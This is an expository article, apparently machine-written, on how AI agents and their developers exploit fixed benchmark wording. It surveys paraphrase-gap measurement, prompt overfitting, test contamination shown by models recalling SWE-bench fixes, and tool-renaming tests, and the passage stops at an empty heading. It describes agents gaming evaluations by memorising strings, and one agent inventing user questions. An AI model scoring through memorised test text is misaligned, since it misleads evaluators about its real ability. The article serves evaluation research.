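# Fixed wording in AI agent evaluations: how agents exploit it and how paraphrased instructions and generated feedback counter it

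## What an agent reads during a test, and why fixed text is a problem

An agent evaluation tests an AI system, the *agent*, on a task that takes several steps. At each step, the agent chooses an action and reads the result before choosing again. Everything outside the agent is the *environment*, including the simulated world, the tools, and the program that writes the text the agent reads. Many current agents run on large language models, and this text is often their only source of information about the goal, their surroundings, and the effect of their last action.

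Benchmark designers usually write that text once. Every developer who later trains or tests an agent on the benchmark works with the same sentences, sometimes for years. An agent can then score well by reacting to familiar strings, and a developer can tune a prompt to them, even if the agent is weak in the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Fixed wording is common. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark built to counter this problem, lists sixteen other environments that involve language and marks only one as varying its wording.

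### One episode of a household game

In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) print the opening of an episode from ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes. The *instruction*, the text that tells the agent what to achieve, is "put some book on sidetable". The first *observation*, the text that tells the agent the current state of the environment, begins "You are in the middle of a room" and then lists a bed, a dining table, four drawers, a garbage can and two side tables, each with a number. The agent also gets a list of twelve admissible actions, such as "go to bed 1", "look" and "inventory".

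The agent picks "go to diningtable 1". The next observation lists thirteen objects on the table, including "book 3", and the action list has grown to 25 entries because the agent can now pick things up. It chooses "take book 3 from diningtable 1". Now it only has to walk to a side table and put the book down.

*Feedback* is text that comments on the agent's actions, and ALFWorld has little of it. After a successful move, the agent gets a confirmation such as "You pick up the book 3 from the diningtable 1", and after a failed one it gets "Nothing happens". The game, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *ALFWorld*, gives that same reply to a malformed command, a wrong object name and an action that changes nothing, so the agent can tell that a move had no effect but not why.

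The game engine stores the state of the home as a set of logical statements, such as in(mug, microwave) and closed(microwave), and each action replaces some statements with others. The agent succeeds when the statements that define the goal are true, in this case that a book is on a side table. Because this check does not depend on the instruction's wording, an evaluator can reword the instruction without changing the game, the admissible actions or the success condition. Kim and colleagues do this by swapping the instruction when the episode starts. The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task within the step limit, which is fifty in their setup.

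Almost everything the agent reads comes from a *template*, a fixed sentence with slots that a program fills in, such as "Put some [item] on [place]". The agent's developer then puts the benchmark's text inside another template. The one in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), for instance, opens with "You are an expert agent operating in the ALFRED Embodied Environment" and has slots for the task, the recent history, the current observation and the admissible actions.

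| Part of the episode | Example | Who fixes the wording | What varies between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "put some book on sidetable" | Benchmark's authors | Task type, object and place |
| Observation | "You arrive at diningtable 1." | Benchmark's authors | Places, objects and their numbers |
| Action list | "take book 3 from diningtable 1" | Benchmark's authors | Which actions are possible |
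| Feedback on failure | "Nothing happens" | Benchmark's authors | Nothing |
| Wrapper prompt | "You are an expert agent…" | Agent's developer | Contents of the slots |
| Success check | A book is on a side table | No wording: a logical condition | The condition |

### ALFWorld and LIBERO

ALFWorld has six types of household task: placing an object somewhere, placing two, examining one under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling one before placing it. It includes 3,553 training tasks and 274 evaluation tasks. A program generates the instructions from twelve templates, two for each task type.

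LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated robot tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer, with fifty human demonstrations per task (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *LIBERO*). Developers use it mainly to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Each task has a single instruction string. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that developers fine-tune each released model on ten of these strings and then test it on the same ten, character for character.

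Both benchmarks keep training and test data apart in other respects, which can make their scores seem more reliable than they are. ALFWorld has a "seen" evaluation set, in which familiar rooms contain rearranged objects, and an "unseen" set with new rooms. The usual evaluation uses the same templates for both, so a good score on the unseen set is evidence that the agent can handle new rooms, but not that it can handle new phrasings. Shridhar and colleagues also collected goal descriptions from human annotators. These contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that never occur in the templated instructions, which gives an idea of how narrow the templates are.

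### The inference behind a score

If an agent scores 90% on a test of household tasks, it completed 90% of the tasks when the instructions were worded in one particular way. Readers normally take the score as a claim about household tasks in general, which assumes that the agent would do about as well if the same tasks were worded differently.

In symbols, let *S*(*w*) be the agent's success rate under wording *w*, and let *w*₀ be the benchmark's own wording. The published score is *S*(*w*₀). What most readers want to know is *S*(*w*) for the wordings that users would actually choose. A *paraphrase* is a different wording that asks for the same task under the same conditions, and the *paraphrase gap* is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points:

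paraphrase gap = *S*(*w*₀) − average of *S*(*w*) over the paraphrases

The part of an agent's success that disappears when the text changes and the task does not is its *wording dependence*.

This subtraction tells us about the agent only if the paraphrases carry the same information as the original. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) formalize this condition in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. They take a set of formulations of the same prompt, which may differ in layout and order as well as in words, and assume that the best possible agent reading any one of them could earn as much reward as the best possible agent reading the original. Under that assumption, a drop in success must come from how this particular agent handles the text, not from missing information.

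The assumption behind the score does not always matter. If a warehouse program will issue every instruction from the benchmark's template, *S*(*w*₀) is the right number, and an agent that depends on the template will perform no worse in use. That dependence becomes a problem when people write the instructions, or when another program writes them in its own format.

An invented example shows how much a single score can leave out. Agents A and B each attempt 100 household tasks with the benchmark's instructions, and each completes 90. An evaluator then rewords all 100 instructions. In 45 of them only the verb changes, from "put" to "set". In the other 55 the name of the object changes too, so "put some book on sidetable" becomes "set a novel on the side table". A replacement name, such as "novel" for "book", is an *object synonym*.

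| | Original wording | Reworded | Paraphrase gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Agent B | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

Agent A goes to the dining table, finds "book 3" and takes it. Agent B still looks for an object whose label matches a word in the instruction, a method that worked before. No label in the room contains "novel", so it passes the book, searches the drawers and runs out of steps. It completes 40 of the 45 tasks in which the object kept its name, about the same rate as before, and none of the other 55.

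With the original instructions, matching labels and understanding the request lead to the same actions. Running more episodes with those instructions would only have made the 90% estimate for both agents more precise.

### Three things that look like wording dependence

Agent A's two-point difference may be due to chance. Language models usually pick their output partly at random, so the same agent will complete a slightly different number of the same tasks each time. With 100 episodes per run and a true success rate of 90%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about four points. Agent B's fifty-point difference is far too large to be chance. Turning off sampling does not fully remove the variation. Li and colleagues saw repeated runs of a deterministic robot policy diverge on some episodes, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic on a busy processor.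 An evaluator can roughly estimate the noise by running the original wording twice before looking at any paraphrase.

A faulty paraphrase can also cause a drop. One group of LIBERO tasks asks the robot to put a bowl on a plate in a scene with two identical bowls, and the original instruction identifies the right bowl by its position. If a paraphrase shortens this to "put the bowl on the plate", even a flawless robot has to guess and will be wrong about half the time. The paraphrase then no longer meets the condition that Aissi and colleagues set. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues told their paraphrase checkers to reject a wording if the intent was "too vague to tell".

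Leaked answers are a separate problem. If the agent's training data included solutions to the test tasks, the agent may in effect have memorised that the book in this room is on dining table 1. It may then go straight there however the evaluator phrases the request, so its score would still overstate its ability after rewording. Moving the book would expose the memorisation. Cheng and colleagues therefore randomise the text and, in several of their environments, also randomise hidden facts about the world, such as which rooms connect. The two problems can occur together when an agent has memorised a route and uses the exact instruction string to look it up. In that case rewording lowers the score, but only a change to the world can show that the agent relied on a memorised route.

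### Prompt overfitting and prompt hacking

Either the model or the prompt can depend on the test's exact wording, and the difference matters because the two are often used separately after the test.

*Prompt overfitting* is dependence on wording that training has put into the agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One common route is *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer lets the agent attempt tasks and adjusts the weights so that actions from successful runs become more likely. If every run uses the same sentences, an agent that has only attached the right actions to those sentences can earn as much reward as one that understands the task. Aissi and colleagues say an agent trained with one formulation has overfitted if its expected reward under that formulation is significantly higher than under at least one other formulation in the set. Because the paraphrase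 gap is an average, an agent can have a small gap and still be overfitted in this sense.

The definition also doesn't show how much of the difference existed before training. Language models are sensitive to phrasing even without training on the benchmark, so an evaluator who wants to attribute the difference to that training should give the same paraphrases to the model from before it.

*Prompt hacking*, as Cheng and colleagues use the term, means overfitting an agent to one environment through its prompts, without changing the model's weights. In computer security, the term instead refers to attacks that trick a model into misbehaving. The developer of an overfitted agent knows the environment's text and writes a prompt around it. An ALFWorld prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) shows what such tuning can look like. It includes a list of the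 valid command formats, a rule to use "move" because "put" is not supported, and an explanation that "Nothing happens" means the action failed.

Most of this prompt is ordinary documentation, like the list of commands a person would want for an unfamiliar program, so using it isn't obviously cheating. But with the rule about "Nothing happens", the agent doesn't have to work out for itself that a move has failed, and the rule applies only to that exact string. If the environment returned "That had no effect" instead, the rule would no longer match, and a weak model might repeat the failed action. The rule about "put" is even more fragile because "put" is the command in the original ALFWorld paper, so the prompt would give an agent wrong information in a version of the game that follows the paper.

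An evaluator can find out which of the two is present by replacing the developer's prompt with a plain one, keeping the same weights, and measuring the paraphrase gap again. If the gap stays, the cause is in the model, and anyone who builds on that model inherits it. If the gap shrinks because the agent now does worse on the original wording, part of the published score came from the prompt, and another team using the same model with its own prompt should not expect to reproduce that score.

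## How agents and their developers come to exploit fixed wording

An agent that has memorized which actions go with a benchmark's fixed sentences can get as much reward in training as one that understands them. A method that adjusts an agent's weights by reward alone therefore does not favor understanding over memorization.

A benchmark expresses what a task requires, *m*, as a sentence, *f*(*m*). If *f* never changes and gives different tasks different sentences, an agent can find the right behaviour by looking up the sentence. For every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that responds to *m*, another policy responds to the string *f*(*m*) and chooses exactly the same actions. Their actions can differ only when an evaluator introduces a new wording. The policy that uses the meaning then acts as before, but training has not determined what the other policy does with a string that was not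 in its training.

An agent can also do well by ignoring text. The opening line of a wrapper prompt is the same in every episode, so it carries no information about what to do next. An agent that skips this line scores no lower, and would also pass a test that rewords the line.

Whether training produces an agent that depends on fixed wording is determined by what the model could do beforehand and which habit is quicker to learn. In a network that starts from random weights, "put" is no more closely connected to "set" than to "heat". A pretrained language model already connects "put" with "set", and training on one fixed text may or may not disturb that connection. Wording dependence can therefore arise without lowering the agent's reward, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does. The same argument applies to trajectory fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate recorded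 runs of a stronger agent. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) found that agents trained this way were unusually brittle to small interface changes.

### Text games with the meaning removed

To test whether an agent uses the meaning of its text, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, removed that meaning from twelve interactive fiction games, text adventures such as *Zork I* in which the player reads a description and types a command. Their agent was a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, which estimates how many points the agent can expect from each command the game would accept at that moment. The network converts the description and the command into vectors, using text encoders that learn only from the game's score.

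In the altered version, a hash function turned each text into an integer, and the integer seeded a random generator that produced a fixed vector. The same text always got the same vector, but two texts that differed by one word got unrelated ones. In the living room of *Zork I*, the command "move rug" became 0x3a04, and the description of the trap door under the rug became 0x103b. A person could hardly play such a game. The agent did about as well as before:

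| Game | Score with normal text | Score with hash codes | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pentari* | 26.5 | 51.9 | 70 |
| *Ludicorp* | 12.7 | 14.8 | 150 |
| *Library* | 15.7 | 17 | 30 |
| *Detective* | 290 | 290 | 360 |
| *Zork I* | 39.4 | 35.5 | 350 |
| Average share of points, all twelve games | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1 |

Hashing lowered the score only in *Zork I*. It made no difference in six games and raised the score in the other five.

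The set-up explains most of this. The agent was trained and scored on the same game, which behaved almost identically every time, and it chose from a short list of valid commands instead of composing its own. So it only needed to recognise a situation and remember what had worked there, and hash codes still let it tell situations apart. When Yao and colleagues cut each description down to the name of the location, different situations looked alike and the average score fell to 0.12.

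To test what the agent had learned, Yao and colleagues froze the text encoders from *Zork I* and retrained the rest of the network on its sequel, *Zork III*. Encoders trained on real English did worse than the random codes. A variant also trained to recover the agent's last command from the descriptions before and after it scored about 1 point out of 7, against roughly 0.3 for the codes. That score is still low, but it suggests that encoders retain meaning only when some part of the training requires it.

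None of these agents played well, and even the best averaged only a quarter of the available points. Memorising also has limits, which Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) investigated in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*. They gave the agent both a text encoder and a hash code summarising where it was and what it had last seen in each room. On six games this raised the average share of points from 0.28 to 0.36. The code helps because a small change in the text can matter a great deal. For example, a player needs a lantern in the inventory to survive underground, but an encoder may represent having it and lacking it almost identically.

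When Gu and colleagues then removed the text encoder and left only the code, the average dropped to 0.21. The score in *Zork I* fell from 51.2 to 4.1, although *Detective* hardly changed. With a single code for the whole situation, a room with the window open is as unfamiliar to the agent as a different house, so the agent has to learn each combination separately. The 2021 agent had avoided some of this because it hashed the description, inventory and location separately, so two situations with the same inventory still shared part of their code. An agent can therefore rely on memory instead of understanding when the same few strings recur often, but not when there are too many combinations to visit. Benchmark instructions filled in from a dozen templates are close to the first case.

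Chen and Chen (2026) nearly repeated the blindfold experiment with a modern agent on ALFWorld. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, they wrote a script that visits cupboards and tables in a fixed order, based on where each kind of object usually lay in the training games, and checks at each stop only whether the target is there. The script solved all 134 unseen games. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. It solved 91.8% of those games normally and 74.6% when every observation was blank.

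The model could manage without observations because the list of admissible actions gives the same information. For example, "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears only when there is a bowl in cabinet 4. When Chen and Chen also filled the list with false "take" actions, the model's success rate fell to 23.9%. So the agent does read, but a high score does not show which text it reads. It had also largely stopped attending to the fixed message confirming a successful action. When they replaced that message with "Nothing happens", the agent's next move almost never changed. Chen and Chen caution that valid actions never fail silently in training, so the agent may have had no reason to learn to check.

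### Prompt overfitting in fine-tuned language models

The game-playing networks of 2021 knew no English at the start, so their indifference to meaning is not very surprising. Aissi and colleagues studied models that already knew English. They define prompt overfitting as occurring when *J*(π, *P*ᵢ) is significantly greater than *J*(π, *P*ⱼ) for some *P*ⱼ in the set of formulations, where *J* is the expected reward of agent π and *P*ᵢ is the formulation it trained on. In practice, they compared success rates and used a chi-squared test to judge whether the rates differed across formulations by more than chance would explain.

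The experiments used two text environments. In BabyAI-Text, the agent moves through a grid with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and reads observations like "You see a purple box 2 steps left". It has to explore and keep track of where things are. In TWC-Medium, the agent must put two or three misplaced objects where they belong in a single room, which depends more on common sense about households. In both environments, the agent reads its goal, the possible actions, the current observation and what it is carrying. The prompt formulations arrange this information differently.

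| Formulation | Arrangement | The goal, as it appears in TWC-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Labelled lines: actions, goal, observation, inventory | "Goal: clean the Kitchen" |
| P1 | The same labelled lines, with the goal first | "Goal: clean the Kitchen" |
| P2 | A pair of tags around each piece, as in an XML file | "clean the Kitchen", between two tags |
| P3 | Continuous prose by a human writer, with an introduction about a messy house | "Your goal is to clean the Kitchen" |
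| P4, kept for a final test | New section names, a new order and a context section | "What you need to do: clean the Kitchen" |

The room description and object names are word for word the same in all five, so the experiment measures dependence on layout and framing.

The main models were Flan-T5 with 78 million and 780 million parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. Each chose among the listed actions according to the probability it assigned to their text, and trained for 500,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in five separate runs. On TWC-Medium, training with P0 alone raised success on P0 from at most 45% to above 90% for both Flan-T5 models, and from at most 20% to about 85% for GPT-Neo. Changing the layout after training lowered success by more than 30 points in the worst cases, P3 in TWC-Medium and P2 in BabyAI-Text. Missing information cannot explain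 the drop on P3, because its introduction adds a hint, absent from P0, to look for anything out of place.

When the agent still succeeded, it often took longer. In one example, the 780-million-parameter model alternated between the same two actions four times under P2 before finishing the task.

Aissi and colleagues trained two larger models only on P0 in TWC, and their success rates fell less on P1 to P3. Llama with 7 billion parameters succeeded in 90% of episodes on P0 and in 72%, 75% and 79% on P1, P2 and P3, a paraphrase gap of about 15 points. Flan-T5 with 2.7 billion parameters succeeded in 93% on P0 and in 89%, 84% and 74% on the other three, a gap of about 11 points.

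Training fairly clearly caused the differences between formulations in the 780-million model. Before training, it did badly in both environments, with no significant difference between the four formulations. The differences became significant after training on P0. The 78-million model already varied by formulation before any training, so its later differences are harder to attribute to training. But training on P0 also taught the agents a good deal that carried over to the other formulations. The 780-million model's average over all four formulations in TWC-Medium rose from 38% to 83%. An agent can therefore meet the formal definition of overfitting even when most of its improvement doesn't depend on the exact prompt.

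### What the hidden states show

Aissi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the vectors in which a model encodes its prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Prompts in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99 even when they described different situations and goals. Prompts that described the same situation in two different formats had a similarity of only about 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the model. In a two-dimensional plot, the prompts form separate clusters by format.

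The results do not support the idea that these clusters cause the overfitting. The clusters existed before training, and training on P0 barely changed them. Similarity across formats went from 0.376 to 0.382 in the smallest model and from 0.552 to 0.539 in GPT-Neo. Training on all four formulations did not remove the clusters either, although it largely evened out the success rates in TWC-Medium. A model can evidently represent two formats very differently and still learn to act correctly on both. The clusters do show that nothing in ordinary reward training pushes a model to treat two layouts of one situation as the same, which is consistent with the constant-string argument.

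### Two remedies, and an unseen formulation

The simpler remedy was to train on all four formulations, drawing one of P0 to P3 at random for each episode. An agent that relies on exact strings then has to learn a separate response to each. Success became more even across the four, but the agents did not reach the peak achieved by training on a single formulation. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a possible reason while fine-tuning models on tasks that do not involve agents. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings of the same example called for changes in opposite directions, and averaging those changes reduced their size by about a fifth.

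The other remedy was a *contrastive loss*, an additional penalty on the model's hidden vectors. For a given situation, the penalty compares two distances:

penalty = max(0, *d*(same situation, two formats) − *d*(two situations, same format) + 1)

Here *d* is the squared distance between two vectors. The penalty is zero only when *d* between two formats of the same situation is smaller, by at least 1, than *d* between two situations in the same format. This is the reverse of the clustering described above. The agent still collected rewards only under P0, and P1 to P3 were used only in the penalty term. With the penalty, the similarity between formats rose to about 0.81 in the two Flan-T5 models and 0.94 in GPT-Neo.

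Aissi and colleagues then tested both kinds of agent on P4, which neither had met in training. These are the success rates in TWC-Medium:

| Model | Trained on P0 to P3 | Trained on P0 with the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |

The contrastive agents scored higher each time, though for the 780-million-parameter model the difference is about as large as the reported spread. They also answered questions about the environment more accurately. When asked how many objects were in a given place, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 25% for agents trained on four formulations and 13% for agents trained on one. The advantage was less consistent in BabyAI-Text. Averaged over P0 to P3, the 780-million-parameter model did slightly better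 with four formulations (85%) than with the contrastive loss (82%), and GPT-Neo still did worse on P3 when trained with the contrastive loss.

P4 is also an easier test than "unseen" suggests, because its context section repeats P3's messy-house introduction word for word, and both remedies had exposed the models to P3. Testing one new arrangement of familiar sentences in one environment gives only weak evidence that an agent will cope with whatever people type.

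Later work is another reason to be cautious about the ranking. Sadrieh compared training methods on non-agent tasks and found that training on several paraphrases raised accuracy the most, while the gains from a contrastive loss on the training data did not carry over to the test data. Those experiments used supervised examples, not rewards, so they do not directly contradict Aissi and colleagues.

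All the models in the 2024 study were small and are now old. The largest had 7 billion parameters, and even this modest set of experiments took 10,800 hours on A100 processors and 6,400 on older ones. However, Kim and colleagues found that more recent agents trained with reinforcement learning also succeed less often when the instruction is reworded.

There is also evidence that training on fixed wording can reduce a model's sensitivity to paraphrasing. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models with one fixed instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much their performance varied across paraphrases of that instruction. The variation shrank by 54 to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and did not clearly change in the 8-billion model.

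This result is consistent with the argument, because every one of Choi's training examples asked for the same judgement and the model never needed the instruction. A model that learned to make that judgement whatever the instruction said would be just as insensitive to paraphrase, although his experiment does not establish that this happened. An agent in ALFWorld, however, needs the instruction to find out whether to heat the mug or cool it. Rewording is therefore likely to cause more trouble when the text changes from task to task than when it is the same in every task.

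### Developers who fit a prompt to one text

Prompt hacking can follow the same pattern, with the developer in place of the training algorithm. The developer writes a prompt, runs the benchmark, reads the failures, changes the prompt and runs it again, each time keeping whatever raises the score on the benchmark's exact wording. The score doesn't measure whether a prompt would still work if the benchmark were reworded, so the developer, like the algorithm, gets no reason from it to prefer one that would.

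Cheng and colleagues argued in 2023 that when a task's text never varies, a developer might find a prompt that solves one particular wording of the task and mistake it for a better agent. Many agents of the time relied heavily on prompt templates written for a single task, and many benchmarks let the agent's designer decide how to describe the environment in words.

Such tuning can make a large difference. Sclar and colleagues, whose earlier work Sadrieh reviews, found that accuracy on ordinary language tasks differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

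A developer's gain from a search like this comes partly from luck and partly from fitting the prompt to the benchmark's wording, and repeating the test reveals only the luck. If twenty prompts all had a true success rate of 70% and the developer tried each on 100 episodes, the best would score about 79% on average by chance, and a second run of that prompt on the same benchmark would bring it back to around 70%. A prompt fitted to the benchmark's sentences would keep its high score in the second run and lose it only when the sentences changed.

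In response, Cheng and colleagues made the task instruction part of the LLF-Bench environment, so that it comes from the benchmark rather than the agent's developer. They also built eight very different sets of problems, from writing poems to parking a car, and encourage developers to run the same agent on all of them. A developer can still write a long prompt about one set, but it will be of little use in the other seven. LLF-Bench also randomises the wording, so there is no fixed text to tailor an agent to.

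### Test text in the training data

A model can become familiar with a benchmark even if its developers don't tune it for the test. Popular benchmarks are public, and companies train language models on huge amounts of public text, so a model may have seen the exact sentences of the test, perhaps with the answers.

Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, use rewording to look for this on question benchmarks. Their tool, the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector or C-BOD, has one language model rephrase every question while the answer options stay as they are. The model under test answers both versions. C-BOD then counts the questions it gets right only in the original wording, *b*, and those it gets right only in the new wording, *c*. If familiarity with the text does not matter, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard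 test for paired results, measures the imbalance as

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

C-BOD flags a model as overfitted when the imbalance is statistically significant and *b* is the larger count. The method does not need access to the training data.

On MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, C-BOD flagged 22 of 27 open models with one set of rewordings and 20 with another. The average drops were small, around 2% of the original score. All five OpenAI models in the study also did significantly worse on the reworded questions. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate, went from 90.6% to 88.4%.

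Drops of that size are less certain evidence of memorised text than the tool's name implies. Some of the rewordings are harder to read. One replaces "is NOT a characteristic of bacteria" with "fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms", which could lead a model to answer wrongly even if it had never seen the original. Another is wrong because it leaves out "reciprocal" from a mathematics question about 7 divided by the reciprocal of a number, which changes the equation. Cohen-Inger and colleagues checked their rewordings with a similarity measure, a second language model and human review, and corrected the 1 to 2% that the second model rejected, but even a few remaining errors matter when the whole effect is about 2%.

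They also report that larger and more accurate models tend to lose more, and read this as a sign that these models depend more on the benchmark's phrasing. The pattern arises partly because the smallest Llama model scored only 28%, barely above guessing among four options, so its score had little room to fall. A better test would also apply the same kind of rewording to new questions that no model has seen. An equal drop on those questions would indicate a general sensitivity to phrasing, and only an additional drop on the public questions would point to exposure.

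Direct evidence that models recognize test tasks comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents built from 500 real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent must change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, for up to fifteen turns, to find out what they remembered.

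All the models tested could reproduce the fix or the task text for at least some of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and a fragment of the bug report, which said that the program "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the correct class and method and the exact condition that the human programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change from an identifier and a one-line description, and quoted the programmer's comment above the change. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the identifier to give details of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

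In the GPT-5.2 example, part of the task's wording helped the model retrieve the answer, and rewording should disrupt that kind of lookup. But each of these prompts also contained the identifier, and that alone was enough for Gemini. During a real test, the agent sees the project's code, which can identify the task just as well. On another task, GPT-5.2 recalled the name of a parameter from the project's release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the bug report did not clearly ask for it. An evaluator who reworded the report but left the code unchanged would have had no reason to expect GPT-5.2 to stop recalling the name.

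## Choosing which texts to vary, and testing tool names

The texts a test rewords determine which kinds of wording dependence it can find. The table lists the main candidates. The *system prompt* is the standing text that comes before the task and contains the rules and the list of commands.

| Text | Dependence it would reveal | What can change while the task stays the same | How the change could make the task harder |
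|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Matching words in the request to labels in the room | Verbs, sentence form, object names | A synonym fits two different objects |
| Layout of the system prompt | Finding information by its position or heading | Order of sections, headings, tags | A long list separates the goal from the current state |
| Observations | Reacting to a familiar string, not to the state it describes | Sentence patterns, order of data fields, date formats | "03/04" no longer shows which number is the month |
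| Action and tool names | Calling tools by habit | Names of tools and their parameters | "z7" gives no hint of what the tool does |
| Feedback | Noticing a failure only by one fixed message | Wording of confirmations and errors | The new message omits the reason for the failure |
| Reward text | Reacting to a set phrase, not to how good the result was | Phrasing and scale, such as "8 out of 10" or "80%" | "Good" replaces an exact score |

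It is best to vary one kind of text at a time, as Aissi and colleagues did with the layout of the prompt. If an evaluator changes all six at once and the success rate falls by thirty points, nobody can tell which text the agent depended on. Testing each change separately takes seven runs, one with the original text and one for each change, while testing every combination would take 64. An eighth run with all six changes shows whether their effects add up. They may not, because an agent might cope with a new tool name if a familiar error message helps it correct its first wrong call, but fail when both the name and the message are new.

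Kim and colleagues applied the same principle within the instruction, varying the wording of the action and the object separately before combining them. This let them trace most of the loss to object synonyms. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score paraphrased instructions separately from changes to the environment. However, their environment score combines reordered data fields, new date formats and renamed parameters, so a developer can't tell from a bad score which of these caused it.

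The same word often occurs in several texts, such as the instruction, the observations and the action list. If "book" becomes "novel" only in the instruction, the agent has to connect the two words. If it changes in all three, the agent can still match labels, so the test reveals much less. Evaluators normally want a new tool name to appear everywhere, however, because an example in the prompt that still uses the old name would contradict the list of valid commands.

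### How PIPE renames tools

An agent's *interface* consists of the names, descriptions and call formats of the actions or tools it may use. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (ICML 2026) introduced PIPE, a procedure that rewrites the names in the interface but leaves the tool descriptions, the tasks and the environment's behaviour unchanged.

PIPE places a small program between the agent and the environment. The program replaces the tool names in everything the agent reads and translates the agent's calls back to the original names. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent reads that it can "press" a button and writes press[xx-large]. The program sends click[xx-large] to the store, which works as before.

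Each environment has two rewritten versions. One uses synonyms, such as "find" for "search" and "press" for "click", and several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the meaning. The other uses meaningless symbols, such as z1 and z2. In both versions, the program rejects the old names. In the synonym version, for example, an agent that writes "click" gets an error message with instructions to use "press" instead.

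The paper applied PIPE to six environments from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, two existing collections of agent tasks, and named the results AgentBenchPlus and AgentGymPlus. Both include ALFWorld but rewrite different parts of it, so an ALFWorld result on one can't substitute for a result on the other. AgentGymPlus renames thirteen game commands, so that "go to" becomes "navigate to". AgentBenchPlus renames only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which the agent must write before its reasoning and its move.

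PIPE summarises the effect as a score difference:

Δ = ½ [*S*(synonyms) + *S*(symbols)] − *S*(original)

This is the paraphrase gap with the sign reversed, except that *S* is an average reward in environments that award partial credit, such as WebShop. The scores for the two rewrites are also worth reporting separately. One fine-tuned agent in AgentGymPlus scored 85.8 on WebShop with the original names, 50.6 with synonyms and 75.0 with symbols. Its Δ was −23, but synonyms lowered its score over three times as much as symbols did.

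### Agents fine-tuned on recorded runs

The largest losses occurred in the AgentLM models from *AgentTuning* (2023). Zeng, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 attempt six kinds of agent task and kept 1,866 runs, nearly all fully successful. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models to imitate these runs, mixing in ordinary conversations. The runs included 351 from WebShop and 538 from a database-querying task.

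| Agent and task | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b, WebShop | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b, database | 42 | 2 | 13.3 |

The "14b" is presumably the model with 13 billion parameters, since Zeng and colleagues released only 7, 13 and 70 billion.

This kind of training makes each word of the recorded replies more likely, including the tool name. When every recording uses the name "click" for a tool, a model can reproduce the recordings without using the list of valid commands. Agents in AgentGymPlus kept writing "click" after being told to use "press", and "go to desk 1" after being told to use "navigate to". Other failures didn't involve old names. In the rewritten database task, one agent used the new command for giving an answer, but it answered with the column heading "Total" without running a query, then invented further questions from the user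 and answered those as well.

Zeng and colleagues had concluded that their training brought out abilities the models already had and did not overfit them to agent tasks. Their evidence was that AgentLM made fewer basic errors and did better on six kinds of task it had not been trained on. Neither finding shows how the model would handle a familiar task under new names.

In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) independently repeated the WebShop test on the smallest AgentLM, which has 7 billion parameters. Its reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when "search" and "click" became "find" and "press", but it still earned 75.7 with neutral identifiers like "function_01". That last result is hard to reconcile with the 3.1 that the larger AgentLM scored with symbols. The two experiments used different symbols and may have presented them differently in the prompt, and neither tested which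 difference mattered. At least in the 7-billion model, a near-synonym seems to have triggered the old habit while an unfamiliar identifier did not. An evaluator who tried only one kind of replacement could have concluded that this agent was robust or that it had collapsed, depending on the kind.

Tajdini and colleagues also swapped the two names, so that each suggested the other action, and the reward dropped to zero. The swap is not a fair paraphrase, because a misleading name gives the agent false information.

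### Measuring the preference for old names

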